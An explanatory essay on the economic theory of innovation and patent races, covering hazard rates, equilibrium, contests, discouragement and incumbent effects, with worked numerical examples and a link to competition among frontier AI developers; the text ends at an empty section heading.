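# How leaders and followers behave in innovation races, and what carries over to frontier AI developers

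## What an innovation race is, and what to find out about one

An innovation race is a competition in which two or more parties pursue the same discovery or product and the first to reach it gains more than the rest. The parties are usually firms, though laboratories and governments race too. Most of the economic theory builds on a handful of papers from around 1980 on whether rivalry makes firms spend too much or too little on research. The theory is now also used to think about frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A developer that finds itself ahead has to decide whether its lead is large enough to let it slow down.

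The textbook case is the patent race. A patent is a temporary legal right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In *Patent races*, Belleflamme (2014) describes firms that choose how much to invest in research to file first and secure a dominant market position. The prize in a race is everything the winner gains by finishing first, including any patent, money, market position or influence. A race is winner-take-all if everyone but the winner gets nothing.

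The leader is the competitor closer to the goal, and the follower (sometimes called the "laggard") is the one further away. *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003) gives the sequencing of the human genome as an example. The public Human Genome Project was well under way when a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged it in 1998. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up sharply in 1999. Celera, the follower at the start, still completed a draft in 2000 and, by Doraszelski's account, won.

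Cases this clear are rare. As Belleflamme points out, firms file patents for many reasons besides beating a rival, so it is hard to tell from patent records who was racing whom. The literature is mainly theoretical, so anyone who applies it has to check a model's assumptions against the race at hand.

### Hazard rate, value and equilibrium

Nobody knows when a research project will succeed, so economists treat the date as random and describe it by a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the project succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. If the hazard rate is h per year, the chance of success in the next short time dt is h × dt. When h is constant, the chance of success by time t is 1 − e^(−ht), and the average wait is 1/h years. A constant rate of 0.70 per year gives about an even chance of success within a year. A hazard rate can exceed 1 because it is not a probability.

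The value of being in the race is what a competitor's place in it is worth: the prize it can expect, less the costs it can expect, with a discount for delay. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, explains it by analogy with an asset. Whoever holds an asset worth V, instead of selling it and banking the money, gives up interest of rV a year, where r is the interest rate. The holding has to earn that much back. A place in a two-firm race earns it as follows:

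r V = h₁(P − V) + h₂(L − V) − c

The firm wins at hazard rate h₁, giving up its place in the race, worth V, for a prize worth P. Its rival wins at hazard rate h₂, leaving the firm with the loser's payoff L, which is zero if the race is winner-take-all. Until one of them wins, the firm spends c a year on research.

A firm's best effort depends on its rival's effort, and the rival faces the same problem. Economists cut the circle by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing alone. In a Markov perfect equilibrium each strategy depends only on the current state of the race, such as the number of steps that each side still has to complete, and not on how the race arrived there. Each strategy must also be a best reply from every state, including states that the race may never reach. In symbols, let s be the state, σ₁ and σ₂ the two firms' strategies, and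 V₁(σ₁, σ₂ | s) the value to firm 1 from state s onwards. The equilibrium condition for firm 1 is

V₁(σ₁, σ₂ | s) ≥ V₁(σ′, σ₂ | s) for every state s and every alternative strategy σ′,

and the same must hold for firm 2.

Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, defend the restriction because it prescribes the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality and disregards past events that no longer affect payoffs. It also removes many of the equilibria in dynamic games, so a model yields a sharper prediction. They report an objection from the game theorist Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a bargainer's strategy is to demand half of a surplus, but the bargainer has demanded 60% for seventeen rounds. The other side must still expect a demand for half in the next round, which is odd given that experience. Maskin and Tirole answer that the example is really about uncertainty over the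 bargainer's preferences, and that a version of the concept in which players update their beliefs can handle it. Another drawback for studying races is that the restriction rules out, by assumption, an understanding in which two firms each hold back for as long as the other has always done so, because that behaviour depends on history.

### The memoryless race

In *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979), identical firms compete for a single prize. Each firm chooses how much to invest, which determines its constant hazard rate (its chance of succeeding per unit of time, if it hasn't already). The first to succeed wins the whole prize, so a firm's chance of winning is its hazard rate divided by the sum of all the firms' hazard rates. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) changes how firms pay. *Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum, 1981) and *A Dynamic Game of R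 and D* (Reinganum, 1982) let firms vary their effort over time.

All of these are memoryless races, in which past research does not affect today's chance of success, because the hazard rate is constant. The chance that a project is still unfinished at time t is e^(−ht). If it is unfinished after s years, the chance that it stays unfinished for another t years is e^(−h(s+t)) / e^(−hs), which is again e^(−ht) and does not depend on s. Rolling a die until a six comes up works the same way, since a hundred failures do not make a six more likely on the next roll. In Reinganum's 1982 version, firms do build up a stock of knowledge, but each addition is as likely as any other to complete the invention, so a larger stock does not improve a firm's prospects.

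A firm that has worked for ten years and one that started this morning therefore have equal chances of success tomorrow if they put in equal effort today. One may have a larger budget or a better laboratory, but no firm can ever pull ahead. For this reason, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues remarked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that such a competition is not really a race. The memoryless model is still useful because it isolates the effect of rivalry from the effect of a lead, and because it describes the last stage of races in which leads do exist.

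### A worked example: two firms with one step to go

In the two-step race, two identical firms must each complete two steps in order. The first to finish both wins a prize of 1, and the other gets nothing. The interest rate is 0.1 a year. A firm that puts in effort x completes its current step at hazard rate x and pays x²/2 a year, so doubling its effort doubles its speed and quadruples its annual cost. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) studies a similar two-stage patent race between two firms.

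Suppose that both firms have finished the first step. What remains is a memoryless race. Let v be the value of a firm's place in it, x the firm's own effort and y its rival's. Over a short time dt the firm wins 1 with chance x dt, loses its place with chance y dt, and otherwise carries on. Setting its expected gains against the interest forgone gives

r v = x(1 − v) − y v − x²/2

An extra unit of effort raises the hazard rate by one unit. That increase is worth 1 − v, because the winner collects a prize of 1 but gives up its place in the race, which is worth v. The extra unit costs x, and effort is best when this cost equals the gain, so x = 1 − v.

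For a lone firm, y = 0. Substituting v = 1 − x into the equation gives x² + 0.2x − 0.2 = 0, and the positive solution is x ≈ 0.36. The firm values its position at about 0.64 and waits 2.8 years on average. It does not hurry, because delay costs it only interest and working faster is expensive.

With two identical rivals, y equals x, and the same substitution gives 1.5x² − 0.9x − 0.1 = 0. Each firm now chooses x ≈ 0.70 and values its place at about 0.30. To check this, winning adds 0.696 × 0.696 = 0.484 a year, the danger of losing subtracts 0.696 × 0.304 = 0.212, and effort subtracts 0.242. The remaining 0.030 is a tenth of 0.304, as it should be.

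Effort nearly doubles even though a rival makes each firm less likely to win, because the rival also reduces the value of staying in the race after failing today. The gain from winning now rather than continuing, 1 − v, rises from 0.36 to 0.70, so each firm has more reason to try. Each firm's extra effort then leads the other to increase its own. If one firm kept to the lone firm's effort of 0.36, the other's best reply would be about 0.60. The best reply to 0.60 is about 0.68, and the sequence settles at 0.70. Doraszelski's 2008 paper shows that firms respond to a rival's greater effort by increasing their own whenever losing is worth less than continuing the race, which is always the case when the winner takes all.

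The first success now arrives earlier, after 0.72 years on average, but the two firms together are worth 0.61, less than the lone firm's 0.64. Their extra spending on research slightly exceeds the benefit of the earlier success.

Whether further rivals raise effort again depends on when the firms pay. In Loury's model, each firm pays a fixed sum at the start, so more competitors reduce its chance of winning but not its costs. Loury found that each firm then invests less, although the innovation still arrives sooner because more firms are trying. In Lee and Wilde's model, firms pay as they go and stop when one of them wins. More competitors therefore reduce both a firm's chance of winning and the length of time it has to pay, and each firm invests more. The table shows both patterns in the one-step example. In the last column, each firm pays x²/2 once, at the start, instead of every year.

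| Number of firms | Effort of each, yearly cost | Value to each, yearly cost | Average wait in years, yearly cost | Effort of each, one-off cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.46 |

The two effort columns can be compared by direction but not by level, because the firms face different total costs. Even with a one-off cost, adding a first rival raises effort here. The decline Loury found starts only when a third firm joins.

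Reinganum sided with Lee and Wilde, because real firms stop work when a rival beats them to a patent. That seems right for salaries and laboratory supplies. A firm that must build a plant before it can begin is closer to Loury's case, and most large projects involve both kinds of spending.

### Contests: the other standard description

Many economists leave time out altogether and model a contest. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, defines one by its contenders, the efforts they make before someone receives the prize, the cost of those efforts, and a contest success function, which turns everyone's efforts into each contender's chance of winning. The commonest function is due to the economist Gordon Tullock. Contender i, with effort xᵢ, wins with probability

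pᵢ = xᵢᵏ / (x₁ᵏ + x₂ᵏ + … + xₙᵏ)

The exponent k measures how strongly effort affects the outcome. At k = 0, every contender has the same chance of winning, whatever its effort. At k = 1, a contender's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. This is called a lottery contest because each unit of effort works like one ticket in a draw.

If the prize is 1 and each unit of effort costs 1, the equilibrium effort in a lottery contest with n equal contenders is (n − 1)/n² each. Two contenders spend 1/4 each and three spend 2/9 each, so individual effort falls as rivals join, while the total rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Loury's race shows the same pattern because it has a similar structure. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate, and firms commit their whole outlay beforehand, as contenders do in a lottery contest.

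In an all-pay auction, the highest effort always wins, with no role for luck, and everyone pays for their effort, including the losers. No pair of fixed efforts can be an equilibrium. If the two efforts are equal, either contender gains by adding a little. If they differ, the loser would do better to spend nothing or overtake, and the winner would do better to trim its effort to just above the loser's. Contenders therefore have to randomise. With two equal contenders and a prize of 1, each picks an effort at random between 0 and 1, and on average their combined spending equals the prize. Konrad (2007) notes in *Strategy In Contests* that if the two value the prize differently, their expected total spending never exceeds the lower valuation.

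Contests are easier to solve and to reproduce in a laboratory than races, but they leave out the sequence of events. In these basic versions, everyone chooses once, so nobody can react to a rival's progress. They are better suited to studying how much competitors will spend in total than what a leader does when it learns it is ahead.

### The questions to settle about a particular race

The memoryless race model assumes answers to most of the difficult questions, so it clearly predicts that rivalry raises effort. In a real race those questions are open, and their answers can weaken or reverse that prediction.

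- Can the follower overtake? Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish a follower that becomes the new favourite from one that wins by luck while still behind. A follower that can hope only for luck may give up.
- Does past work accumulate? If today's chance of success depends on years of earlier research, a newcomer cannot match an established rival merely by spending as much. Knowledge can also decay, for instance when experienced staff leave.
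- What does second place pay? The loser in the example gets nothing. In Reinganum's 1982 model a loser may be able to imitate the invention at once and for free, and additional rivals can then lower each firm's effort instead of raising it.
- Can a competitor buy speed with risk or poor quality? The only way to go faster in the example is to spend more. Real competitors can also gamble on an untried method, or skip tests.
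- Is the goal known to be reachable? The firms in the example never doubt that effort will eventually succeed. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, drop that assumption, and their firms grow more pessimistic as time passes without a success, cut their investment and may leave the race.
- Does it matter who wins? A loser in the example is indifferent to the winner's identity. A firm may mind much more about losing to one rival than to another, and a government almost certainly will.
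- Can the rivals make a deal? Under common control the two firms in the example would each choose an effort of about 0.27 instead of 0.70, and would together be worth 0.73 instead of 0.61. Both have something to gain from an agreement to slow down, provided that each can trust the other to keep it.

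## Judging whether a lead will discourage the follower

It makes sense to ask first whether the follower can overtake the leader, because in some races a follower that can't will stop competing. A leader preempts its rivals when it acts early enough, or is far enough ahead, that they give up or stay out. In the extreme case, a head start of a few days is enough.

### How a tiny head start can end a race

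Suppose a race involves no luck. The leader needs six more periods of work and the follower needs seven. Each period costs a firm 1, and the first to finish collects 10. Neither firm can work faster, and a firm that stops cannot re-enter.

We can solve such a race by reasoning backwards from the finish. If both firms are still working when the leader has one period left and the follower two, the leader will pay 1 to collect 10 whatever the follower does. The follower's next payment would buy nothing, so it quits. One period earlier, when the leader has two periods left and the follower three, both firms can foresee this, so the follower quits then rather than waste a payment. The same argument applies to every earlier period, so the follower never starts, and the leader works alone for a profit of 4.

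The chance of a lucky win may not be enough to keep a follower in the race. In a model by Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's hazard rate rises with its experience, the total time it has spent on research, and firms cannot change their speed. In one example, the hazard rate is 0.02 a year for each year of experience, research costs 1 a year, the prize is 10 and there is no interest. On average, a lone firm succeeds after 8.9 years and makes a profit of about 1.1. If two firms work side by side, the first success comes after 6.3 years on average, but each firm wins only half the time and expects to lose about 1.3, so the race is profitable only if one firm runs it alone.

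If one firm starts a month before the other, the late starter quits at once, even though it would still win about 49% of the time if both stayed to the end.

About a year and a half into the race, a firm has enough experience that it would rather continue, even against an active rival, than leave. The leader reaches that point slightly sooner than the follower. From then on, nothing can drive the leader out, and the follower, which still expects a loss at that moment, has to leave. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower leaves at the start rather than pay to compete with a leader it cannot drive out.

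The argument holds only if research is profitable for one firm but not for two firms that both stay to the end. In the example, that is true only for prizes between about 9 and 12.5. At a prize of 13, the follower would expect a small profit even against the leader, so it would stay. The leader must also be certain of remaining ahead. In the example it is, because both firms gain experience at the same pace. The argument also requires that neither firm can bind itself in advance. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that if the follower could commit irrevocably to continuing, the leader might be the one to leave.

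### What keeps a follower in the race

Leapfrogging means a follower becomes the new favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues show two ways it can happen, both of which restore competition.

A lead may not discourage the follower if the research is divided into separate steps. For example, a firm may have to make a preliminary invention before it can start on the patentable one, and everybody learns when a firm has made it. A follower with less experience may be lucky and make the preliminary invention first. It is then the favourite, and the old leader may quit. A follower may therefore stay in a race that cannot support two firms to the end, because the next breakthrough will decide which of them leaves.

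The follower may be willing to compete only for a limited time. Suppose that experience raises a firm's chance of making the preliminary invention. After some time, the leader has so much experience that it would no longer quit if the follower made that invention first. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower may leave at the start, stay throughout, or work until that point and then leave if neither firm has succeeded.

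The other way is for firms to see each other's effort only after a delay. In this version, the research itself involves no luck. In each period, a firm can take one step at a low cost or two steps at more than double that cost, and it chooses without knowing its rival's choice. If both firms reach the goal in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are exactly tied, each has an even chance of winning.

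Let one step cost 1, two steps cost 3 and the prize be 10, with the leader one step from the finish and the follower two. If the leader were certain to take a single step, the follower could sprint, taking two steps at once, and tie, gaining half the prize for a cost of 3. If the leader were certain to sprint, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted money by sprinting. In equilibrium, both firms therefore randomise. Each sprints 40% of the time; otherwise the leader takes a single step and the follower quits. The follower wins the prize in 12% of cases, and its average winnings just cover its costs.

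If both firms are one step further back, the leader has two steps left and the follower three. If the follower sprints and draws level, each firm has one step left. Both will then sprint, and each expects half the prize minus the cost of 3, which is 2. Drawing level costs 3, which is more than the follower expects to gain, so it quits. Fudenberg and colleagues find in general that a follower two or more steps behind always gives up, while a follower one step behind may fight if the goal is close enough. With a larger prize, a follower one step behind will fight from further away, but a follower two steps behind still gives up.

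A follower will therefore contest a lead only if it can close the gap before the leader notices. Halving the leader's delay in noticing halves the largest lead the follower will contest, and with no delay any head start is decisive. Better monitoring by the leader thus makes a small lead more discouraging. The follower always expects zero profit in this model, but Fudenberg and colleagues do not emphasize that result. They note that a follower could expect to gain if the discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long enough.

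Some firms hide their progress altogether. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms whose innovations improve in random jumps that only the owner sees. Each firm decides when to file for a patent, and the first to file earns more. If progress is public, the fear of being beaten makes each firm willing to file a less valuable innovation, which makes its rival willing to file something less valuable still. If progress is secret, each firm files when its innovation passes a threshold, which falls only gradually as the firm grows more worried that its rival is about to file. Under some further assumptions, secrecy makes the race last longer on average.

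In that model, preemption means reaching the patent office first, and no firm gives up because it is behind, so the model does not directly measure discouragement. But it does show how much the quick collapse of competition depends on firms seeing each other's position. A follower cannot react to a lead it does not know about, so a leader that wants its rival to give up may have to reveal its progress, which risks helping the rival catch up.

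### Solving the two-step race

In a staged race, the first firm to complete a fixed number of steps wins. The simplest such race in which one firm can be ahead has two steps. Its last stage, when each firm has one step left, is already solved, with each firm exerting an effort of 0.70 and valuing its position at 0.304. Grossman and Shapiro work backwards from there.

Suppose that the leader has one step left and the follower two. Let a be the leader's effort and A the value of its place, and let b and B be the same for the follower. If the leader succeeds, it collects 1 and the race is over. If the follower succeeds, the firms are level and each place is worth 0.304. Setting expected gains against interest, as before, gives

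0.1 A = a(1 − A) + b(0.304 − A) − a²/2

0.1 B = b(0.304 − B) − aB − b²/2

Each firm's best effort again equals the value a success would add, so a = 1 − A for the leader and b = 0.304 − B for the follower. Solving these gives efforts of a ≈ 0.47 and b ≈ 0.25. The leader's position is worth about 0.53 (A) and the follower's about 0.05 (B).

At the start, both firms have two steps left. Let x be the effort of each and C the value of each place. A success makes a firm the leader, and a success by its rival makes it the follower:

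0.1 C = x(A − C) + x(B − C) − x²/2, with x = A − C

This gives x ≈ 0.35 and C ≈ 0.18.

The leader achieves the next success, and so wins the race, with probability 0.47/(0.47 + 0.25), or about 65%. In the other 35% of cases the follower draws level and the leader then wins half the time, so the leader's overall chance of winning is about 83%. The table also includes a case in which the follower has a third step to complete, to show the effect of a wider gap.

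| Steps left (leader, follower) | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 (level) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 50% |
| 1, 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 83% |
| 1, 3 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 98% |
| 1, 1 (level) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 50% |

Falling behind cuts the follower's effort by almost a third because completing a step is now worth less to it. At the start, a step would have given it a lead worth 0.53. Now a step would only draw it level, a position worth 0.30 because both firms then put so much effort into competing. The leader still has 0.47 to gain from finishing, nearly twice what the follower gains from its next step. When the follower is two steps behind, the leader's effort is close to the 0.36 of a firm with no rival.

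Firms compete hardest when they are level with one step to go, and only about 35% of races reach that state. In the others, the firm that completes the first step wins without its rival catching up.

### When the follower quits altogether

The follower in the two-step race has little hope of winning, but it keeps going at a quarter of a unit of effort because a small effort costs almost nothing. Grossman and Shapiro allow for a fixed cost that a firm pays for as long as it stays in the race, however little effort it makes. They find that the follower drops out if the value of being level with the leader is less than the lowest average cost of progress, meaning the least it can pay per unit of hazard rate.

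In the example, a fixed cost of 0.04 a year is enough to make the follower drop out, though it is little more than the 0.03 a year the follower was spending on effort before. A level position is now worth 0.27, while progress costs at least 0.28 per unit, so catching up no longer pays. Both firms still enter the race, since either might take the lead, and they compete harder for the first step, with an effort of 0.45 each instead of 0.35. The firm that completes this step first continues alone with an effort of 0.44 and is certain to win, whereas without the fixed cost its chance would be 83%.

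Several of these patterns hold beyond the example. Grossman and Shapiro prove that whenever cost rises ever more steeply with effort, the leader works harder than the follower, both speed up if the follower draws level, and level firms compete harder near the end of the race than at the start.

How firms change their effort when one first goes ahead is less certain. The leader has a reason to speed up because it is closer to the prize, but also a reason to relax because its rival is weaker. The follower has less to gain, but may respond to a faster leader by working faster itself. Grossman and Shapiro simulated races with a wide range of prizes, costs and interest rates, and found that the leader usually sped up if the follower stayed in. The follower never sped up in these simulations, although they also constructed a special case, with no interest and only two possible speeds, in which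 both firms do. The follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were large, the prize was small, the interest rate was high or extra speed was very expensive.

### Position and gap

A tug-of-war is a race in which only the gap between competitors counts, and the first to open a large enough lead wins. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) uses this as its main model and finds that the leader makes more effort than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. The same results hold in its second model, a race with stages, but only under certain conditions.

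The difference arises because a tug-of-war has no finishing line that both sides approach together. Rivals who are level are back where they began, however long they have been competing, and will exert the same effort as on the first day. In a staged race, level rivals exert more effort when the end is near. In the two-step race, their effort is 0.35 when both have two steps left and 0.70 when both have one. Predicting effort in a staged race therefore requires knowing how much work remains as well as the size of the lead.

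According to Doraszelski, the leader in such models invests more and tends to move further ahead, so the race starts with a short, intense battle whose winner then finishes with little pressure from its rival. In Doraszelski's own model, however, the follower can work harder than the leader. Laboratory evidence is also mixed. *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), a patent-race experiment, gave Harris and Vickers only limited support, while *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* found effort highest among tied players and lowest among followers.

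### The discouragement effect

The discouragement effect is the fall in a competitor's effort when they are behind, because catching up takes effort and winning is unlikely. Economists have studied it most closely in contests made up of a series of battles, such as a tennis match or a run of primary elections. Models of these contests usually leave out time and interest, which makes the effect easier to see.

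Konrad (2010), in *Dynamic Contests*, analyzes a contest in which the first side to win two battles gets a prize of 1. Each battle is a lottery contest, so each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. If each side has won one battle, each expects a net gain of 1/4 from the last. A side leading by one win to nil therefore gets 1 if it wins the next battle and expects 1/4 if it loses, so it fights for the difference of 3/4. The follower expects 1/4 if it wins and gets nothing if it loses, so it fights for only 1/4.

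With these stakes, the leader spends about 0.14 on the second battle and the follower about 0.05. The leader wins that battle 75% of the time and the whole contest 87.5% of the time. If the follower evens the score, each side spends 0.25 on the last battle. A contest between equals therefore becomes lopsided after a single result, which may have been due to luck.

The effect is strongest when each battle is an all-pay auction, where the side that puts in more effort always wins. If a best-of-three contest is tied at one win each, both sides would put so much effort into the last battle that neither expects a net gain from it. The follower therefore has nothing to gain from winning the second battle and gives up after losing the first. Because both sides know this, they fight the first battle as if it were the last. Konrad describes the same pattern in a tug-of-war, where the two sides compete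 fiercely in the middle, but once one moves ahead, the other lets it win.

Discouragement does not always favour the leader. Konrad also reports a result by McAfee on a tug-of-war in which losing does more harm than winning does good. Close to the end, the side facing defeat has more at stake than the side about to win, so it will fight harder. The leader therefore gains nothing by getting that close, and the side facing defeat also wants to stay away from the edge, so the contest can stay in the middle forever with neither side making any effort.

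A lead also counts for less if the follower cares more about the prize. Konrad and Kovenock (2006), in *Multi-battle contests*, study a staged race in which the higher effort wins each battle and the two sides may put different values on winning. If A still needs i battles and values the prize at Z_A, and B needs j battles and values it at Z_B, then A expects a net gain only if

j × Z_A > i × Z_B

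Suppose that A needs three more wins and B only two, but A values the prize at 3 and B at 1. The left side is then 6 and the right side is 3, so B gives up and A wins unopposed, despite being behind. Judging the race by distance alone would wrongly predict that A gives up.

Konrad and Kovenock find that prizes for individual battles also weaken discouragement. If each battle brings its winner a separate benefit, a side that is far behind keeps fighting and has a considerable chance of catching up. They suggest that in research this benefit might be knowledge that lowers the cost of making something else. A firm that can sell what it learns along the way has a reason to continue even when it no longer expects to win.

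### Which rules make a lead last

*On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) identifies exchangeability as the property shared by contests that show this effect. A contest is exchangeable if the order of past wins and losses makes no difference to what follows. For example, a side that has won, lost and won again is in the same position as one that won twice and then lost. Best-of-several contests and tugs-of-war are both exchangeable.

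In an exchangeable contest, an early win counts as much after fifty battles as it did after one, so a leader can keep adding to its advantage until the follower has no reason to try. Deng and colleagues measure this discouragement by total effort, and lengthening the contest does not remove it. In a tug-of-war, total effort stays below the value of the prize by at least a fixed fraction, even as the lead needed to win grows.

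By contrast, the follower keeps fighting when a contest goes to the first side to win many battles in a row. A single loss erases the leader's run and puts its rival ahead, so a lead of a few wins gives hardly more than an even chance of final victory. As the required run grows, total effort approaches the full value of the prize. A tug-of-war behaves the same way if the score has some chance of returning to zero after each battle.

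Deng and colleagues prove that this is the general rule. Total effort comes close to the value of the prize if and only if a side that looks dominant will almost certainly lose its dominance at some point before the end. The result concerns very long contests with clear battles, so it can't be used to predict how hard a particular follower will try. It is useful because it suggests asking whether a success by the follower would merely reduce the lead or cancel it. Two laboratories improving the same method are in something like a tug-of-war. If a new method could make the leader's accumulated work useless, the race is closer to one with random resets.

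### Signs that a lead is decisive

The models disagree about how large a lead has to be, but they point to much the same facts about a real race. A lead is more likely to make the follower give up if:

- One success by the follower would at best bring it level. If a single breakthrough could put it ahead, it has a reason to stay even when the race will eventually support only one competitor.
- Remaining in the race is expensive even at low effort, for example because the follower has to keep a specialised plant open or retain a large staff. The cost should be compared with the value of being level, which can be far below the value of the prize.
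- The leader would quickly learn that the follower was speeding up, and could respond. Published results and public budgets shorten the delay, as do employees who move between the rivals.
- The follower knows how far behind it is.
- The leader's past work keeps its value.
- Partial results bring in no income and have no other use.
- The follower does not want the prize much more than the leader does.

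A follower that cut its spending soon after the leader's last success may already have been discouraged, or it may have run short of money for an unrelated reason.

Whether a follower will keep competing depends on whether it could take the lead while the race is still going on, which people often confuse with its chance of winning. In the race with rising experience, the late starter would win 49% of the time if it stayed, a figure that on its own would suggest a close contest. But it leaves on the first day, because it can never become the favourite and research is not profitable for two competitors.

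A follower may keep competing even if it has no hope of overtaking the leader. In the two-step race, a firm that falls behind can draw level but never lead, so it can win only by catching up and then being lucky. It has a 17% chance of winning this way, and it keeps working for that chance because staying in the race costs it so little.

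## Judging when the leader will ease off and the follower work harder

In some races the leader slows down and the follower works harder than the leader. Whether this happens depends on what the leader would gain from more effort now. That gain may be small because the leader already has enough work under way to succeed, because success would displace profits it already earns, or because it fears provoking a rival.

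### When past work keeps producing results

In a staged race, a firm that stops working has no chance of success until it starts again. Doraszelski drops this assumption. A laboratory may have experiments in progress, such as slow-growing cultures of bacteria, that could succeed even if it starts no new ones. A firm's hazard rate is therefore

h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is current effort and z is the stock of knowledge from past effort. The constants λ and γ set how much each counts. The exponent ψ determines whether each extra unit of knowledge adds less than the one before (ψ below 1), the same (ψ = 1) or more (ψ above 1). The stock grows with effort and decays at rate δ, so it changes at rate u − δz. If γ is zero, the race is memoryless.

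If effort costs u²/2 a year, a firm's best effort is

u = λ(P − V) + ∂V/∂z

Here λ(P − V) is the gain from a better chance of winning now, and ∂V/∂z is the value of adding to the stock. A firm with a large stock will probably win soon whatever it does, so the value of its position, V, is already close to the prize, P. It gains little by hurrying, so it cuts its effort. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

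Suppose one of the two firms in the one-step race starts with a fixed stock of knowledge that gives it a hazard rate of 0.5 a year without further effort. Its effort falls from 0.70 to 0.53, while its rival raises its effort to 0.75, as firms usually do against a faster opponent when the winner takes all. The leader still has the higher total hazard rate, at 1.03, and wins 58% of the time.

Doraszelski solved the full model numerically for 1,458 combinations of parameters, half with ψ = 1 and half with ψ = 2. Leaving aside a few solutions with numerical problems, the follower always worked harder when ψ = 1, so the gap in knowledge closed over time. The follower could still be more likely to lose. In one example, a follower that started with no knowledge against a leader with a large stock won only 28% of the time, even though it worked harder throughout.

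When ψ = 2, knowledge brings increasing returns, so a follower with very little knowledge gains little from the next unit. The follower worked harder than the leader at every combination of knowledge stocks in only 13% of these cases. More often, it started to catch up only after building up a substantial stock.

Two firms do not always compete hardest when they are level. In the one-step example, they spend a total of 0.42 a year when one of them holds all the knowledge and 0.40 when each holds half. The total is higher in the first case because the follower's extra spending exceeds the leader's saving. Doraszelski finds the same pattern whenever ψ = 1, but when ψ = 2, firms compete hardest as equals in 74% of cases.

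These results depend on knowledge being productive by itself. Doraszelski notes that if knowledge helped only in combination with current effort, the leader would have more reason to work. If the leader's knowledge in the example instead makes each unit of its effort 50% more productive, its effort is 0.86 and the follower's is 0.78. To apply the model to a real leader, one should therefore ask whether results would keep arriving if its researchers stopped work for six months. If they would, the leader can ease off.

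### When success would displace existing profits

The firm that leads a market may not be leading the race for the next product. An incumbent has a weaker reason to innovate than a newcomer because the new product would displace profits it already earns, which is known as the replacement effect. If the old product earns 5 a year and the new one would earn 10, the incumbent gains 5 a year by innovating and a newcomer gains 10. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) traces the idea to a 1962 argument by the economist Kenneth Arrow.

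Suppose a firm in the one-step race earns 0.05 a year from an old product until somebody completes the new one. At an interest rate of 0.1, the prize of 1 is worth 0.1 a year forever, so the old product earns half as much as the new one would. The incumbent's effort is 0.23 with no rival, compared with 0.36 for a lone firm that has no old product. When a challenger joins the race, the incumbent's effort rises to 0.66, close to the challenger's 0.69. The replacement effect almost disappears because the incumbent will probably lose its old profits soon whether it innovates or not.

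The effect is also weaker if the old product stays useful. Gilbert points out that a monopolist may be able to sell both versions to different customers, and so earn more from the new product than a newcomer could.

### Whether the incumbent outspends a challenger

Economists disagreed in the early 1980s about whether an incumbent would let a challenger take its place. According to Gilbert's survey, Gilbert and Newbery (1982) treated the race as an auction in which the firm that spends most is certain to get the patent. Reinganum (1983) treated success as uncertain, so spending more only raises a firm's chance of succeeding at any given moment (its hazard rate).

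Their answers also depend on the size of the innovation. An innovation is drastic if the new product is so much better that the old one no longer limits what the winner can charge. A challenger that wins becomes a monopolist if the innovation is drastic, but otherwise it has to compete with the incumbent, which reduces their combined profits.

Suppose the new product is worth 1 to the incumbent if the incumbent wins it. If the challenger wins, the product is worth E to the challenger, and the incumbent is left with L. In an auction for the product, the incumbent will bid up to 1 − L and the challenger up to E. The incumbent therefore wins whenever E + L is less than 1, that is, when competition would destroy some of the profit. Profits from the old product don't affect the bids, because one of the two firms is certain to replace it.

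In an uncertain race, the incumbent keeps earning the old profits until somebody succeeds, so it still has a reason to delay. The table compares the two assumptions, with the old product again earning 0.05 a year.

| Innovation | E | L | Highest bids (incumbent, challenger) | Efforts in a race (incumbent, challenger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drastic | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.66, 0.69 |
| Nearly drastic | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98, 0.95 | 0.64, 0.66 |
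| Far from drastic | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.43, 0.31 |

In the nearly drastic case, the incumbent would win an auction but works less hard than the challenger in a race. When the innovation is far from drastic, the incumbent outbids the challenger in an auction and works harder in a race, because it has a monopoly to protect. Gilbert reports plausible examples in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger, even though success is uncertain. Reinganum's *Innovation and Industry Evolution* models a sequence of drastic innovations, in which each winner enjoys a temporary monopoly and soon loses it to a more inventive challenger.

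Whether firms can sell their patents can change who works harder. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objects that the auction result assumes firms cannot sell their patents afterwards. In the last row of the table, a challenger that won the patent could sell it to the incumbent for anything between 0.4 and 0.7. Salant finds that if firms can make such sales, entrants that are better at research than the incumbent always win.

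*Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect* (Parra, 2019) models how an incumbent's effort depends on how long its old profits will last. As its patent nears expiry, the incumbent has less profit left for a new invention to displace, so it works harder. In Parra's model, a challenger whose invention infringes the old patent must also compensate the incumbent for its lost profits. If courts usually enforce such claims, the challenger bears the cost of replacing the incumbent's product and invests less than the incumbent throughout the patent's life.

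### When a leader can commit first

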